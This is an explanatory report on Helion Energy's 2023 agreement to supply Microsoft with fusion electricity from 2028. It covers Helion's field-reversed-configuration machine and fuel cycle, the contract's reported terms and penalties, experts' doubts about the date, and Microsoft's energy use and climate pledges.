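# Helion Energy's 2023 agreement to supply Microsoft with fusion power from 2028

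## Helion and its fusion machine before the agreement

In May 2023 Helion Energy, a fusion company in Everett, Washington, agreed to sell Microsoft electricity from a fusion plant it had not yet built. No one had yet generated electricity from fusion. Helion (2023) said it expected the plant to be online by 2028 and aimed for 50 megawatts or more after a one-year ramp-up. It said Constellation Energy, a US power company, would serve as power marketer, handling the sale and delivery of the plant's electricity to Microsoft.

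Helion's contract with Microsoft is a power purchase agreement (PPA), in which a customer agrees in advance to buy electricity from a particular plant on set terms. Developers want one before they build because a new plant costs money for years before it earns any, and a signed customer gives investors and suppliers a reason to commit. David Kirtley, Helion's chief executive, told GeekWire that the deal would strengthen the company's ties with suppliers and that having a customer is a key part of getting approval for a grid connection.

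PPAs use two units that are easy to confuse. A megawatt (MW) measures the rate at which a plant produces electricity, while a megawatt-hour (MWh) is the energy that one megawatt delivers in an hour. A 50 MW plant running at full output all year would deliver 438,000 MWh. If it ran a tenth of the time, it would deliver a tenth of that energy but still be a 50 MW plant. Fifty megawatts is modest for a power plant. It is enough for roughly 40,000 homes, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft thinks this startup can deliver on nuclear fusion by 2028*, and is about a third of the capacity of an average wind farm in Washington state.

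New Atlas' *Helion to supply Microsoft with fusion power by 2028, or pay penalties* reports that Helion's long-term price target was around $10 per MWh, compared with about $24 for new solar power. Helion has not published the price Microsoft will pay. At the target price, a full year's output from a 50 MW plant would bring in about $4.4 million, so the first plant was worth far more to Helion as proof of its technology than as a source of income.

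### Fusion and net electricity

Fusion joins two light atomic nuclei into a heavier one. The products have slightly less mass than the original nuclei, and the missing mass is released as energy. Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse in useful numbers only when they move very fast, which in practice requires temperatures of around 100 million degrees Celsius or more. At such temperatures, electrons separate from their atoms and the gas becomes a plasma, a mixture of free electrons and nuclei (ions). Magnetic fields can hold and push a plasma because its particles are charged.

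Physicists have produced fusion reactions for decades, but getting useful energy out of them is harder, and energy gain can be measured in more than one way. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) defines scientific gain as the power released by fusion divided by the external power that heats the plasma, and engineering gain as the electricity delivered to the grid divided by the electricity that the plant feeds back into its own machine. In December 2022, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California reported the first net energy gain from fusion, a scientific gain achieved with lasers. The laboratory's scientists cautioned at the time that fusion power on the grid was still decades away, the Press Herald reported.

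Net electricity is a stricter test, which requires a fusion machine to produce more electricity than it takes to run. Most designs would use the heat of fusion to boil water and drive a turbine, which converts less than half of that heat into electricity. *Introduction to Fusion Ignition Principles* (2024) describes a favourable case in which no energy is lost in heating the plasma and a third of the energy that comes out becomes electricity. Even then, the machine needs a scientific gain of 2 to produce as much electricity as it uses.

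### The cycle, step by step

Helion's machine is designed to generate electricity without steam. It is a long tube ringed with magnet coils. The coils draw their current from banks of capacitors, which store electrical energy and release it very quickly.

At each end of the tube, the machine injects gas, heats it into plasma and shapes the plasma into a field-reversed configuration (FRC). An FRC is a plasma shaped like a smoke ring and held together largely by its own magnetic field. A current flowing around the ring creates that field, whose lines close on themselves inside the plasma. An FRC machine can be simpler and smaller than a tokamak, the doughnut-shaped machine that dominates fusion research, because it doesn't need magnets threaded through the middle of the ring.

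Magnets then fire the two rings at each other at about 1 million miles per hour, according to Helion's *Engineered for power generation*. The rings collide and merge in a central chamber, and the energy of their motion becomes heat, mostly in the ions. Belova, Clark and colleagues (2025), one physicist at Princeton and five at Helion, simulated this step in two dimensions in *Hybrid simulations of FRC merging and compression*. Without added compression, starting the rings 14% farther apart nearly doubled the time they took to merge, and at a still greater distance they drifted apart again. A magnetic field that grew stronger at the two ends made them merge completely.

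Next, the coils around the central chamber sharply increase their magnetic field and squeeze the merged ring until it is hot and dense enough to fuse. Fusion raises the pressure of the plasma, which expands and pushes back on the field. The changing field drives a current in nearby coils (Faraday's law of induction), and this current flows back into the capacitors. This direct energy recovery, which Helion compares to regenerative braking in an electric car, returns part of the new energy from fusion and most of the energy used to compress the plasma.

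A pulse lasts around a millisecond or less, and a power plant would repeat it continuously. The short pulse is also meant to address the oldest problem with FRCs, their tendency to tip over or spin apart. Helion's *Frequently asked questions* says the plasma has to stay well confined only through one cycle of formation, compression and expansion, so many instabilities have little time to grow. Outside physicists later questioned, among other things, whether the plasma ring can survive even one such violent cycle.

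### The fuel and where it would come from

Most fusion projects plan to burn deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, because this pair fuses at the lowest temperature. Helion wants its commercial plants to run on deuterium and helium-3, a light form of helium. Kirtley writes in *Explaining Helion's fusion fuel* that this fuel needs a temperature of about 200 million degrees, while deuterium and tritium begin to fuse at about 50 million.

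Helion accepts the harder fuel because its reaction releases energy in charged particles, which can push on the machine's magnetic field. Deuterium and helium-3 fuse to produce a proton and a helium-4 nucleus, which share 18.3 million electronvolts (a unit for the energy of single particles). When deuterium fuses with tritium, about 80% of the energy leaves with a neutron. Neutrons have no charge, so they fly straight through the field, damage the machine's materials and can yield electricity only through heat.

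The fuel also reacts much less readily, and Helion relies on the high beta of FRCs to compensate. Beta is the ratio of the plasma's pressure to that of the magnetic field outside it. It is 10% or less in most fusion machines and close to 100% in an FRC. At a given field strength and temperature, fusion power per unit of volume rises with the square of beta, so a tenfold increase in beta raises power a hundredfold. Kirtley and Milroy (2023), in *Fundamental Scaling of Adiabatic Compression of Field Reversed Configuration Thermonuclear Fusion Plasmas*, calculated that deuterium and helium-3 cannot break even at low beta but can at high beta, above about 230 million degrees. If the electrons stay much cooler than the ions, the threshold in their model falls to about 116 million. Both men work for Helion, the result comes from a model, and other physicists have since disputed the assumption that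 the electrons stay that cool.

No known source on Earth could supply enough helium-3 for a fleet of power plants. The gas is stable, but so light that it tends to escape the atmosphere. Helion plans to make its own by fusing deuterium with deuterium, which happens in its machines anyway. Hale (2025), in *How to engineer a renewable deuterium–helium-3 fusion fuel cycle*, explains that half of these reactions yield helium-3 directly. The other half yield tritium, which is radioactive and decays into helium-3 at 5.5% a year. Helion would filter both gases out of the exhaust after each pulse, feed the helium-3 back in and store the tritium until it decays.

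Helium-3 would be hardest to supply in a plant's early years. Each power-producing reaction uses one helium-3 nucleus, while each deuterium–deuterium reaction supplies, on average, half a nucleus immediately and another half much later, as tritium decays. A new plant without a stockpile would therefore need about two of these breeding reactions for every power-producing one. Decades later, with a large store of decaying tritium, it would need about one. The breeding reactions release far less energy and half of them emit neutrons, though in the long run these neutrons would carry only about 6% of the energy. Helion plans to start with tritium in the fuel mix and replace it with helium-3 as its machines improve.

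### How much fusion the machine needs

The case for Helion's approach rests on a short piece of algebra. Suppose the machine puts an amount of energy E into a pulse, and fusion adds an amount F. If the machine recovers a share r of the total as electricity, it gets back r(E + F). It produces net electricity when that is more than E, which means that

F / E > (1 − r) / r

With r at one third, as in a steam plant, the right-hand side is 2, the same as in the textbook case above. With r at 0.95, it is about 0.05, so fusion has to add only 5% to the energy already in the pulse. Kirtley likewise argues in *How to make fusion electricity without ignition* that a machine that recovers 95% of its input can produce net electricity while its scientific gain is still below 1.

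Polaris, the prototype that Helion was building in 2023, has capacitor banks that can deliver 50 megajoules per pulse. The table applies the formula to a 50-megajoule pulse. Its last column shows the fusion energy each pulse would need to produce for a plant firing once a second to send 50 MW to the grid.

| Share of energy recovered (r) | Fusion energy needed to break even, as a share of input | The same, for a 50 MJ pulse | Fusion energy per pulse for 50 MW at one pulse a second |
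|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | 2.6 MJ | 55 MJ |
| 0.85 | 18% | 8.8 MJ | 68 MJ |
| 0.70 | 43% | 21 MJ | 93 MJ |

If r falls from 0.95 to 0.70, a machine needs eight times as much fusion to break even. Even with excellent recovery, the plant in this example needs about twenty times as much fusion per pulse to sell power as it would to break even, because the electricity it sells has to come from fusion rather than from recovered input energy.

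The formula assumes that all of the fusion energy stays in the plasma and that the machine recovers it as efficiently as the energy it put in. This is far from true for deuterium and tritium. If only the 20% carried by charged particles stays in the plasma, the threshold at r = 0.95 rises from 5% to about 26%. The assumption is much closer to true for deuterium and helium-3, which is why Helion's design pairs that fuel with the recovery system. The formula also omits the power that a plant draws whether or not it is firing. *Revisiting Fusion in D-3He Plasmas With Spin-Polarized Fuel* (2025) includes that power in a fuller calculation and finds it negligible only if the pulses come fast enough.

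The figures given for r do not all measure the same thing. Helion claims that it can recover electricity at over 95% efficiency, according to Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline*, which also reports a figure of more than 85% for the plasma's energy, from the company's models. Kirtley and Milroy gave more than 90% for the magnetic energy put in. Energy that stays in the magnets and circuits is comparatively easy to recover, whereas energy in the plasma can also escape as radiation or as particles hitting the wall. In the spring of 2023 no FRC machine had yet generated electricity from fusion, so no result could settle the value of r.

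### Helion's record to spring 2023

The idea of colliding two FRCs came from research by John Slough, a physicist at the University of Washington, who continued the work with small space-propulsion contracts after federal funding for unusual fusion concepts ran out. Kirtley, an aerospace engineer whom Slough had hired, thought the idea could be the basis for a company. He founded Helion in 2013 with Chris Pihl and George Votroubek, and took the concept to the start-up incubator Y Combinator, then run by Sam Altman, who later became Helion's chairman and largest investor.

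Helion's early forecasts were wrong. In 2015 it expected to have a 50 MW pilot plant online within four years, and Kirtley expected scientific net energy gain within three. The plant did not come online. In 2023 a representative declined to say whether Helion had reached net energy gain, citing competition. Kirtley told the Press Herald that the first timelines had assumed funding that "ended up taking longer to secure" than expected. This explanation has some support, since Altman's $375 million arrived only in 2021. But although late funding explains why Helion built its machines late, it doesn't show whether they would have performed as forecast if built on time.

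Helion's sixth prototype, Trenta, fired more than 10,000 high-power pulses and reached about 100 million degrees, which the company described as a first for a private fusion firm. That is roughly half the temperature Kirtley gives for deuterium and helium-3. Belova and colleagues, most of them Helion employees, wrote in 2025 that Trenta's fusion performance "still needs improvement" before the technology could supply the grid. They also extrapolated from earlier experiments to an energy gain of about 2 in a machine with a much stronger field. If the extrapolation holds, that gain would exceed every break-even threshold in the table.

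The next test was to be Polaris, the seventh prototype. Helion had said in 2021 that Polaris would demonstrate net electricity as early as 2024, and GeekWire still reported that expectation in May 2023. The claim in the Microsoft announcement was weaker. Polaris would "demonstrate the ability to produce electricity" in 2024. Neuhauser (2026) explains the difference in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*. Demonstrating electricity from fusion requires only that some fusion energy become electricity, however much energy the machine consumes. In the formula, F has to be large enough to measure but need not reach (1 − r)/r of the input.

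By then Helion had 156 employees and had raised $577 million. Investors had committed another $1.8 billion, which Helion would receive only if Polaris, its prototype, met certain milestones. Polaris was still under construction, and Helion planned to start work on the commercial plant before the prototype had shown whether the method could produce electricity.

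## May 2023: the agreement's terms and how experts received it

Helion announced the agreement on May 10, 2023, but the companies never released the contract. Its publicly known terms come from Helion's announcement, remarks by Helion's executives and spokespeople, and reporters' accounts. There is little doubt that a negotiated contract exists. The law firm Orrick reported in *Helion and Microsoft enter into world's first fusion energy purchase agreement* (2023) that it had advised Microsoft, and another firm, Hogan Lovells (2023), reported that it had represented Helion.

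### The terms and where they come from

Helion announced a 2028 start date and a target of 50 MW after a one-year ramp-up. These are statements of intent and do not show what the contract obliges Helion to do.

Some coverage shortened this to 50 MW by 2028. New Atlas wrote that Helion had promised Microsoft at least 50 MW by that year, and The Herald's *Everett nuclear fusion energy company nets first customer* (2023) gave the same date for full output, though it also mentioned the ramp-up. The announced schedule allowed a year after startup to reach 50 MW, so the deadline for full output would fall between January and December 2029, depending on when in 2028 the plant started. A plant producing only a few megawatts at the end of 2028 would not be late. MIT Technology Review's *This startup says its first fusion plant is five years away* (2023) gave the schedule correctly, with the plant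 online in 2028 and at full capacity within a year.

MIT Technology Review reported that Microsoft will pay for the electricity Helion generates, assuming Helion builds and operates the plant. Microsoft did not answer the magazine's questions about whether it was also paying anything up front or had invested in Helion. *Microsoft and Helion have fused hype and greenwash*, a column in the data-center trade publication DCD, says Microsoft is putting in money now, on the grounds that this is how power purchase agreements (PPAs) work. No one has confirmed that claim, and under an ordinary PPA the customer pays as the electricity arrives.

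Helion would not disclose the price. According to bne IntelliNews, a spokesperson told The Hill, a Washington newspaper, that pricing would be "market rate" but did not specify the market. It could be the wholesale power market in the Northwest or the market for long-term corporate contracts for new clean power. Either way, the remark suggests that Microsoft is not paying a large premium for fusion. Helion would bear the loss if the first plant costs more to run than its power sells for. Helion's target of $10 per MWh, which Kirtley also gave to The Verge, is a goal for some later date, not the contract price.

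According to the announcement, Constellation would also market the power and manage its transmission. Constellation was already working with Microsoft. In March 2022 the two companies began a five-year collaboration on software that matches a customer's electricity use with local carbon-free generation hour by hour, according to World Nuclear News' *Microsoft to buy power from Helion fusion plant*. Hourly matching is stricter than matching annual totals, which lets a company count midday solar power against electricity it uses at night. Microsoft also agreed to buy part of its clean energy from Constellation over those five years. Gardner (2023) reports in *Microsoft signs power purchase deal with nuclear fusion company Helion* that the companies did not disclose which Microsoft facilities would get the fusion power.

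The announcement contains nothing about penalties. Kirtley and Helion's spokespeople described them in interviews, and reporters added their own versions. In *Microsoft agrees to buy power from a Sam Altman–backed nuclear fusion startup*, for instance, Gordon (2023) linked the penalty to the plant's output. The accounts differ on which failures by Helion would trigger a penalty.

| Failure that would bring a penalty | Who described it |
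|---|---|
| Helion can't build a fusion system | Kirtley, to The Verge |
| Helion doesn't deliver (no further detail) | Kirtley, in the Press Herald |
| Helion misses the 2028 deadline for putting power on the grid | A spokesperson, in bne IntelliNews |
| Helion doesn't start generating on a set schedule | GeekWire's account |
| Helion can't deliver electricity to Microsoft | Helion, to DCD |
| Helion doesn't provide 50 MW within a year | Gordon's account |

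A machine that sent one megawatt to the grid in December 2028 would meet the deadline the Helion spokesperson described but fall far short of the output in Gordon's version. The start date has better support as a trigger, because the spokesperson described it directly, while the 50 MW version is a reporter's paraphrase. GeekWire also reported that Microsoft and Constellation would receive the money.

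Helion refused to share the contract or give the size of the penalties, so nobody outside the deal knows whether they grow with each month of delay, whether they are capped, or what would excuse Helion from paying. In September 2026, Stiffler (2026) was still reporting uncertainty over Helion's timeline for Microsoft in *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty*.

### How much electricity and money is at stake

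A 50 MW plant running 90% of the time would deliver about 394,000 MWh a year (50 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.9). At $60 per MWh, Microsoft would pay about $24 million a year. The 90% and the $60 are illustrative assumptions, not figures from the companies. Kirtley told Gardner that Helion would put the revenue back into developing more power plants, but at this rate it would need about 24 years of sales to match the $577 million it had already raised, before subtracting operating costs.

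The deal was small for Microsoft too. According to GeekWire, Microsoft already had contracts for more than 13.5 gigawatts of clean power in 16 countries, and Helion's 50 MW is less than 0.4% of that. This slightly understates Helion's share, because Microsoft had relied mainly on wind and solar, which produce at full capacity only part of the time. If the 13.5 gigawatts ran at an average of a third of capacity, it would deliver about 39 million MWh a year, and Helion's plant would add about 1%. Kirtley told The Herald that 50 MW could power a data center or a factory, and Microsoft had more than 200 data centers.

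If Helion's plant never ran, Microsoft could replace its output with one average wind farm in Washington state. Running at a third of its 150 MW capacity, the farm would produce about 438,000 MWh a year, slightly more than Helion's plant would.

### Who loses if no power comes

If Helion failed to deliver the power, it and its investors would lose the most, because they would have paid to build the plant and Helion would owe penalties. On the reported terms, Microsoft would pay nothing for electricity it didn't receive and would buy replacement power elsewhere. It would lose money if it had paid in advance, or if the contract had fixed a price and other power had since become more expensive. Constellation would lose its income from marketing the power and whatever it had spent on arranging transmission, which may be why it too would be owed penalties.

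Kirtley offered the penalties as proof that Helion was serious. "This is a real power purchase agreement," he said in the Press Herald. A company that agrees to large penalties for failure presumably expects to succeed, so the strength of his argument depends on how much Helion would have to pay.

Suppose that signing the contract is worth an amount V to Helion whatever happens later, because it impresses investors and suppliers. Suppose also that missing the schedule costs a penalty D, and that Helion privately puts its chance of success at p. Leaving aside any profit from selling electricity, signing pays when V is greater than (1 − p) × D, which means that

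p > 1 − V / D

If V is $20 million and D is $24 million, about a year's revenue in the example above, signing makes sense for a company that thinks its chance of success is above 17%. If D is $200 million, the company needs to be more than 90% sure. If D is smaller than V, signing makes sense even for a company that is certain to fail. These amounts are invented, but they show why agreeing to a penalty of unknown size is weak evidence of confidence.

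The money could also be hard to collect. Helion had no electricity revenue in 2023, and if its method failed outright, it might have little left to pay with. A guarantee from an investor or a bank would solve this, but the companies have not disclosed one.

Kirtley also defended the deal on practical grounds. He told GeekWire that it would help with suppliers and the grid connection, and told MIT Technology Review that it would let Helion settle on a location and would demonstrate demand for fusion power. These are good reasons to sign, but Helion would get most of the benefits well before 2028, whether or not it later met the deadline. The benefits increase V in the formula, so the more persuasive Kirtley's reasons are, the weaker the signing is as evidence about Helion's chances. Helion's plan to start work on the commercial plant before Polaris had produced results is better evidence of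 confidence, because Helion would lose the money it spent on a failed plant whatever the contract says.

The risk to Helion could also be smaller than it looks. Rupert Goodwins of The Register, whose argument DCD repeats, suggested that the contract might let Helion buy ordinary electricity on the wholesale market and pass it on to Microsoft. Helion's statement to DCD referred to delivering "electricity" and did not specify fusion. If the contract did allow this, and "market rate" meant the wholesale price, Helion would sell replacement power for about what it paid, and failure would cost it very little. Kirtley's remark to The Verge suggests otherwise, since he tied the penalties to building a fusion system.

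### Whether 2028 was realistic

Most of the outside experts reporters interviewed accepted that fusion could eventually supply the grid but doubted the 2028 date. Robert Rosner, a physicist at the University of Chicago, told The Verge that the deal was "the most audacious thing I've ever heard". The Press Herald reported that he expected fusion power on the grid in the late 2030s to 2040, about a decade after Helion's date. He considered Helion's technology among the most promising, but saw serious problems in making enough helium-3 and in sustaining the reaction for long periods. Because Helion's machine is pulsed, the second problem is repeating short pulses reliably. Rosner also doubted that Helion's electricity would ever cost a small fraction of what solar power does.

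Jessica Lovering, who runs Good Energy Collective, a policy group that favours nuclear energy, told MIT Technology Review that Helion still had two big unproven steps to complete: getting more energy out of the process than it put in, and turning that energy into steady, affordable electricity. The two are linked in Helion's design, so poor energy recovery would also make net energy gain harder to achieve. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research group, did not think the task was impossible, but said it required breakthroughs rather than steady progress.

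Paul Wilson, a nuclear engineer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said he would be surprised to see a commercial plant running in 2028. He saw trade-offs in Helion's fuel and in its use of pulses, which remove the need for a sustained reaction but complicate the early engineering. He thought success depended on whether Helion could make a large enough pulse and capture enough of its energy to power the next one. If it could, he thought, the rest of the plant might be easier to engineer than some competitors' designs. Polaris could provide evidence of whether Helion can do both.

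Helion replied that it considered scepticism healthy and that Trenta's results gave it "great confidence" in the 2028 date. Outsiders could do little to check this because the company would not discuss its energy gain.

Helion relies on fusion between deuterium nuclei for its helium-3, which weakens DCD's objection that the company had not addressed how to prevent those reactions. DCD's comparison with fission was stronger. NuScale, a US developer of small fission reactors, had just won regulatory approval and still did not expect to have a reactor running until 2029. Helion was promising to start sooner, though it had not demonstrated that it could produce net electricity.

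In April 2023 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided to regulate fusion machines more lightly than fission reactors, treating them more like particle accelerators. Stein expected this to make approval faster than for a conventional nuclear plant, which can take a decade to license and build. Washington state's Department of Health, which had already approved three of Helion's test devices, would do most of the licensing, according to GeekWire. But the commission still had to write detailed rules, and Helion had not yet announced a site.

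Christofer Mowry, chief executive of the rival fusion company Type One Energy, told the Washington Post, in the report that the Press Herald carried, that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof". As a competitor, Mowry had a reason to cast doubt on Helion, but he also chaired the Fusion Industry Association, a trade group with an interest in optimism about fusion. He was confident that at least some of the world's three dozen fusion companies would succeed in eight, ten or fifteen years, which meant 2031 at the earliest, three years after Helion's start date.

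Others preferred to wait for data. Anne White, a professor of engineering at MIT, called the announcement exciting and told The Verge that forthcoming publications and results would help people understand the approach and its timeline. Melanie Windridge, writing for the industry information service Fusion Energy Insights, welcomed the deal but thought the schedule was hard to judge because so few technical results were available. She wrote that she would not be surprised if 2028 proved too early. She also quoted Altman's July 2022 forecast that Helion was on pace to demonstrate an energy gain above 1 in 2024.

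The deal's supporters mostly discussed what it meant for the fusion market rather than when fusion power would be available. Andrew Holland, head of the Fusion Industry Association, told Gardner that the deal was a vote of confidence and that businesses were starting to believe in fusion. Dennis Whyte, who directed MIT's Plasma Science and Fusion Center, called it a milestone for the market. Scott Hsu, the US Department of Energy's lead fusion coordinator, described what fusion could do for the climate if it became available by the end of the decade, but he did not predict that it would. These comments are compatible with Rosner's forecast, since a contract can show that customers want fusion power without showing when anyone will be able to supply it.

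Holland told CNBC that the 2028 date was "aggressive" but that Helion had a strong plan for reaching it, and POWER (2023), a power-industry magazine, repeated his remarks. Amy Roma, a nuclear lawyer at Hogan Lovells, was even more optimistic and told GeekWire that the pieces were "coming together nicely". She was not an independent observer, because Hogan Lovells listed her five days after the announcement among the lawyers who had represented Helion in the deal.

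### Whether the deal was marketing

The harshest criticism concerned the companies' motives. DCD argued that the announcement served both of them even if no fusion power ever arrived. Helion could show investors the first fusion PPA, and Microsoft gained a reputation as a clean energy pioneer at little cost. DCD's columnist was willing to bet that Microsoft would get no fusion power by 2028, and accused both companies of "hype and greenwash".

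Helion told DCD that it could not discuss the details of the contract but that it faced "significant penalties" if it failed to deliver. This did not answer DCD's question about how large the penalties were. In a later article, *High hopes for fusion*, DCD wrote that Microsoft might be making a brave bid to support a potential winner, or might equally be collecting credit for green intentions without taking any risk. The secrecy of the terms made it impossible to tell. DCD thought an escape clause for Helion was likely, but had no evidence of one.

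Both companies benefited at once, as critics said, but this doesn't show that Microsoft disbelieved Helion. Gordon reported that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Wall Street Journal that the company would not have signed without optimism that engineering advances were gaining momentum. His statement fell well short of predicting fusion power in 2028. Altman was both Helion's chairman and the head of OpenAI, Microsoft's AI partner, which gave outsiders another reason to ask how the deal had come about.

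The charge of greenwashing fits the deal as a whole less well than it fits Helion's claim that the plant would help Microsoft become carbon negative by 2030, which means removing more carbon dioxide from the air than Microsoft emits. On the announced schedule, the plant might not reach full power until late 2029, and it would then add about 1% to the clean electricity Microsoft already had under contract. Smith's statement was more careful and described fusion as a technology that "can be" important.

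Windridge saw value in the publicity because it made more people aware of fusion, but she worried that missed dates would erode the trust the agreement had helped to build. Other fusion companies would lose trust too, and they would receive none of the penalties Helion would owe Microsoft and Constellation.

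## Microsoft's reasons for signing, from 2018 to 2026

Helion's talks with Microsoft began well before the generative AI boom that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Kirtley told GeekWire in May 2023 that they had started five years earlier, in about 2018, with Microsoft's data-center group. He said the companies had since done technical diligence together to check whether Helion's approach would suit Microsoft's energy needs.

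ChatGPT's success can't explain Microsoft's first conversations with Helion, which began earlier, but Microsoft may have signed in 2023 for a newer reason. By then it had made two climate pledges that gave it a use for a power source like Helion's, and its electricity use had more than doubled in three years.

### The climate pledges and the value of steady power

In 2020 Microsoft pledged to become carbon negative by 2030, and it has also committed to using clean power around the clock by then. The carbon pledge covers Microsoft's suppliers as well as its own operations, and Microsoft can meet part of it by paying others to remove carbon dioxide from the air. The round-the-clock pledge covers only electricity, but it requires Microsoft to match its use with clean power in every hour.

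Suppose a data center draws a constant 100 MW, or 2,400 MWh a day. Its owner buys the output of a solar farm that delivers 300 MW for eight hours a day and nothing otherwise. The farm also produces 2,400 MWh a day, so on annual totals the data center runs entirely on clean power. Matched hour by hour, the farm covers the data center's use only during those eight hours, a third of the total. The table shows what happens when the owner buys more.

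| Clean power bought | Energy per day | Share matched on annual totals | Share matched hour by hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solar farm | 2,400 MWh | 100% | 33% |
| Two solar farms | 4,800 MWh | 100% | 33% |
| One solar farm and a steady 50 MW plant | 3,600 MWh | 100% | 67% |

The second solar farm adds nothing to the hourly score, while a steady plant producing half as much energy doubles it. Real portfolios do better than this example because wind often blows at night and batteries can store some of the midday surplus. But the last uncovered hours are expensive to fill with wind, solar and batteries alone, so a company that matches by the hour has reason to pay more for steady power.

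Helion's plant would have this advantage only if it ran reliably. The first machine of its kind will probably stop often for repairs, and Microsoft would then need power from another source.

### Clean energy in 2023, AI in later accounts

In 2023, Microsoft gave clean energy as its reason for signing. Smith wrote to the Washington Post, whose report the Press Herald carried, that the deal supported Microsoft's long-term clean energy goals and would "advance the market" for a new way of bringing clean power to the grid. In *Announcing Helion's fusion power purchase agreement with Microsoft* (2023), Kirtley cited the carbon pledge and did not mention AI.

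The market-building reason fits what Microsoft does elsewhere. Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) describes using early purchases to help new technologies become widely available. Microsoft signs contracts of 10 to 15 years with companies that remove carbon from the air by engineered methods, which helps those suppliers borrow money. It has also allocated $815 million from a $1 billion climate fund to 67 investees. A PPA with a fusion company applies the same idea to electricity, and probably costs Microsoft less at the start because the buyer normally pays only after delivery.

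Later coverage put more emphasis on AI. Scientific American wrote in June 2026 that AI was not the only reason technology companies were signing fusion deals but had "sharpened the urgency". The same month, *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round* (Mathur, 2026) linked Helion's new funding to demand from AI data centers. Kirtley told GeekWire that soaring demand for clean energy had let Helion move faster than planned.

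These accounts explain well why investors put money into Helion in 2026, but they are weaker evidence about Microsoft's decision three years earlier. Data centers were a factor from the start, but Microsoft also needed them, and the power to run them, for email, storage and business software. The company's electricity figures help to separate the two explanations. The table uses data from Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) to compare each year's use with the output of a 50 MW plant running continuously.

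| Fiscal year, ending in June | Electricity used (million MWh) | Growth on the year before | 50 MW plant's share of use | Emissions (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10.8 | – | 4.1% | 12.9 |
| 2021 | 13.6 | 26% | 3.2% | 13.8 |
| 2022 | 18.2 | 33% | 2.4% | 13.6 |
| 2023 | 23.6 | 30% | 1.9% | 16.1 |
| 2024 | 29.8 | 27% | 1.5% | 16.2 |
| 2025 | 37.0 | 24% | 1.2% | 20.3 |

Microsoft's electricity use was already growing by about 30% a year when it signed, and most of that growth came before ChatGPT. The growth rate has since fallen slightly, although the amount added each year is larger. Microsoft therefore had a strong reason to look for new power in 2023 even without AI, but AI may still have made the company expect the growth to continue.

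### What 50 MW can and cannot do

The small size of the purchase is another reason to doubt that Microsoft signed mainly to power AI. In 2023 the company used about 2,700 MW on average and had more than 200 data centers, so a typical one drew at most about 13 MW. Helion's 50 MW could have run about four. The largest AI data centers are now built for around 1,000 MW or more, and Helion's plant would supply about a twentieth of the power for one.

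Microsoft's electricity use rose by 7.2 million MWh in fiscal 2025. Helion's plant, running nonstop for a year, would cover about 6% of that increase. In the same year, Microsoft found more than 690 MW of unused power capacity in its existing data centers, almost 14 times Helion's planned output, and reassigned it to new work.

The deal makes more sense as a way to gain access to a technology than to get electricity. If the first plant works, Microsoft will have years of experience with the supplier and data on how the machine performs, and Helion will have a working plant to show other customers and lenders. Microsoft will have lost little if the plant fails. No one outside the companies knows whether the contract also gives Microsoft a claim on the output of later plants, which could be worth far more than the first 50 MW.

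Microsoft also has an interest in fusion as a supplier of computing to the people working on it. Microsoft Research's *Microsoft Fusion Summit explores how AI can accelerate fusion research* (2025) describes a research agreement with the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory and work with ITER, the large international fusion experiment in France, which uses Microsoft's AI software. The article, published two years after the Helion deal and three years before the planned start date, calls scalable fusion energy "still years away".

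### The 2030 pledges now

Microsoft's emissions have moved away from its target. They rose 25% in fiscal 2025 and are now 58% above their 2020 level. S&P Global (2026) reports a one-year increase of more than 26%, which matches the total in Microsoft's fact sheet under standard greenhouse-gas accounting.

Part of the jump came from Microsoft's decision to stop buying certificates from existing renewable plants, which had let it claim clean power without adding any to the grid. The emissions it reports for purchased electricity then rose tenfold, to 2.7 million tonnes. The fact sheet also gives a figure that ignores Microsoft's contracts and counts what local grids emitted to supply its electricity. That figure was 12.0 million tonnes, up from 4.3 million in fiscal 2020.

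The figures of 2.7 and 12.0 million tonnes differ because they use different counting methods. Microsoft reports that it matched all of its electricity use in fiscal 2025 with renewable energy over the year. About 93% came from its own contracts and similar purchases, and the rest came from renewable power already in the grid's supply. These annual figures don't measure how much of its use Microsoft matched hour by hour.

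Even running nonstop, Helion's 50 MW plant would avoid only about 142,000 tonnes of emissions a year, or 0.7% of Microsoft's total, based on the average emissions of the grids that supply Microsoft. The saving would probably be smaller in Washington, where dams supply much of the electricity. Most of Microsoft's emissions come from sources other than the electricity it buys. Emissions from capital goods, which include new buildings and servers, rose from 3.4 million tonnes in fiscal 2020 to 9.0 million in fiscal 2025.

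Helion's plant may also reach full power too late to contribute much to Microsoft's 2030 environmental targets, which are set by fiscal year and so fall due in June 2030. Neuhauser reported in September 2026 that the plant would not reach full power before 2029 or 2030, so it would have at most about 18 months at full output before the deadline, and possibly none.

Microsoft still officially aims to be carbon negative by 2030, and its chief sustainability officer still says the target is feasible, according to Uko (2026) in *Microsoft struggles to fulfill its 2030 sustainability promise amid carbon-heavy AI expansions*. The hourly pledge looks less secure, as Fortune (2026) reported that executives had weighed shelving it. Dropping it would remove one of Microsoft's best reasons to prefer Helion's power to more wind and solar, though data centers would still need electricity at night.

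Fortune also reported that in June 2026 Microsoft agreed to power a new data-center complex with a very large gas plant that Chevron is to build in West Texas. Microsoft has been willing to use gas power when it needs a great deal of electricity for AI within a few years.

### Larger purchases of nuclear and fusion power

In 2024 Microsoft agreed to a much larger purchase of steady clean power, from nuclear fission. It signed a PPA with Constellation, the company that will market Helion's electricity, to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor, now called the Crane Clean Energy Center, closed in 2019 because it was losing money. It can produce about 835 MW and, running 90% of the time, would deliver about 6.6 million MWh a year, equal to 18% of Microsoft's electricity use in fiscal 2025.

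The restart's risks concern repairs, licences and cost rather than whether the reactor can generate electricity, since it did so for decades. Microsoft's 2026 report presents nuclear power as a possible way to meet growing demand from data centers and AI, because it is consistently available. The report is more tentative about fusion, which it describes as a "next-generation" source whose potential Microsoft is "exploring". The passage on Helion gives neither a date nor an amount of power.

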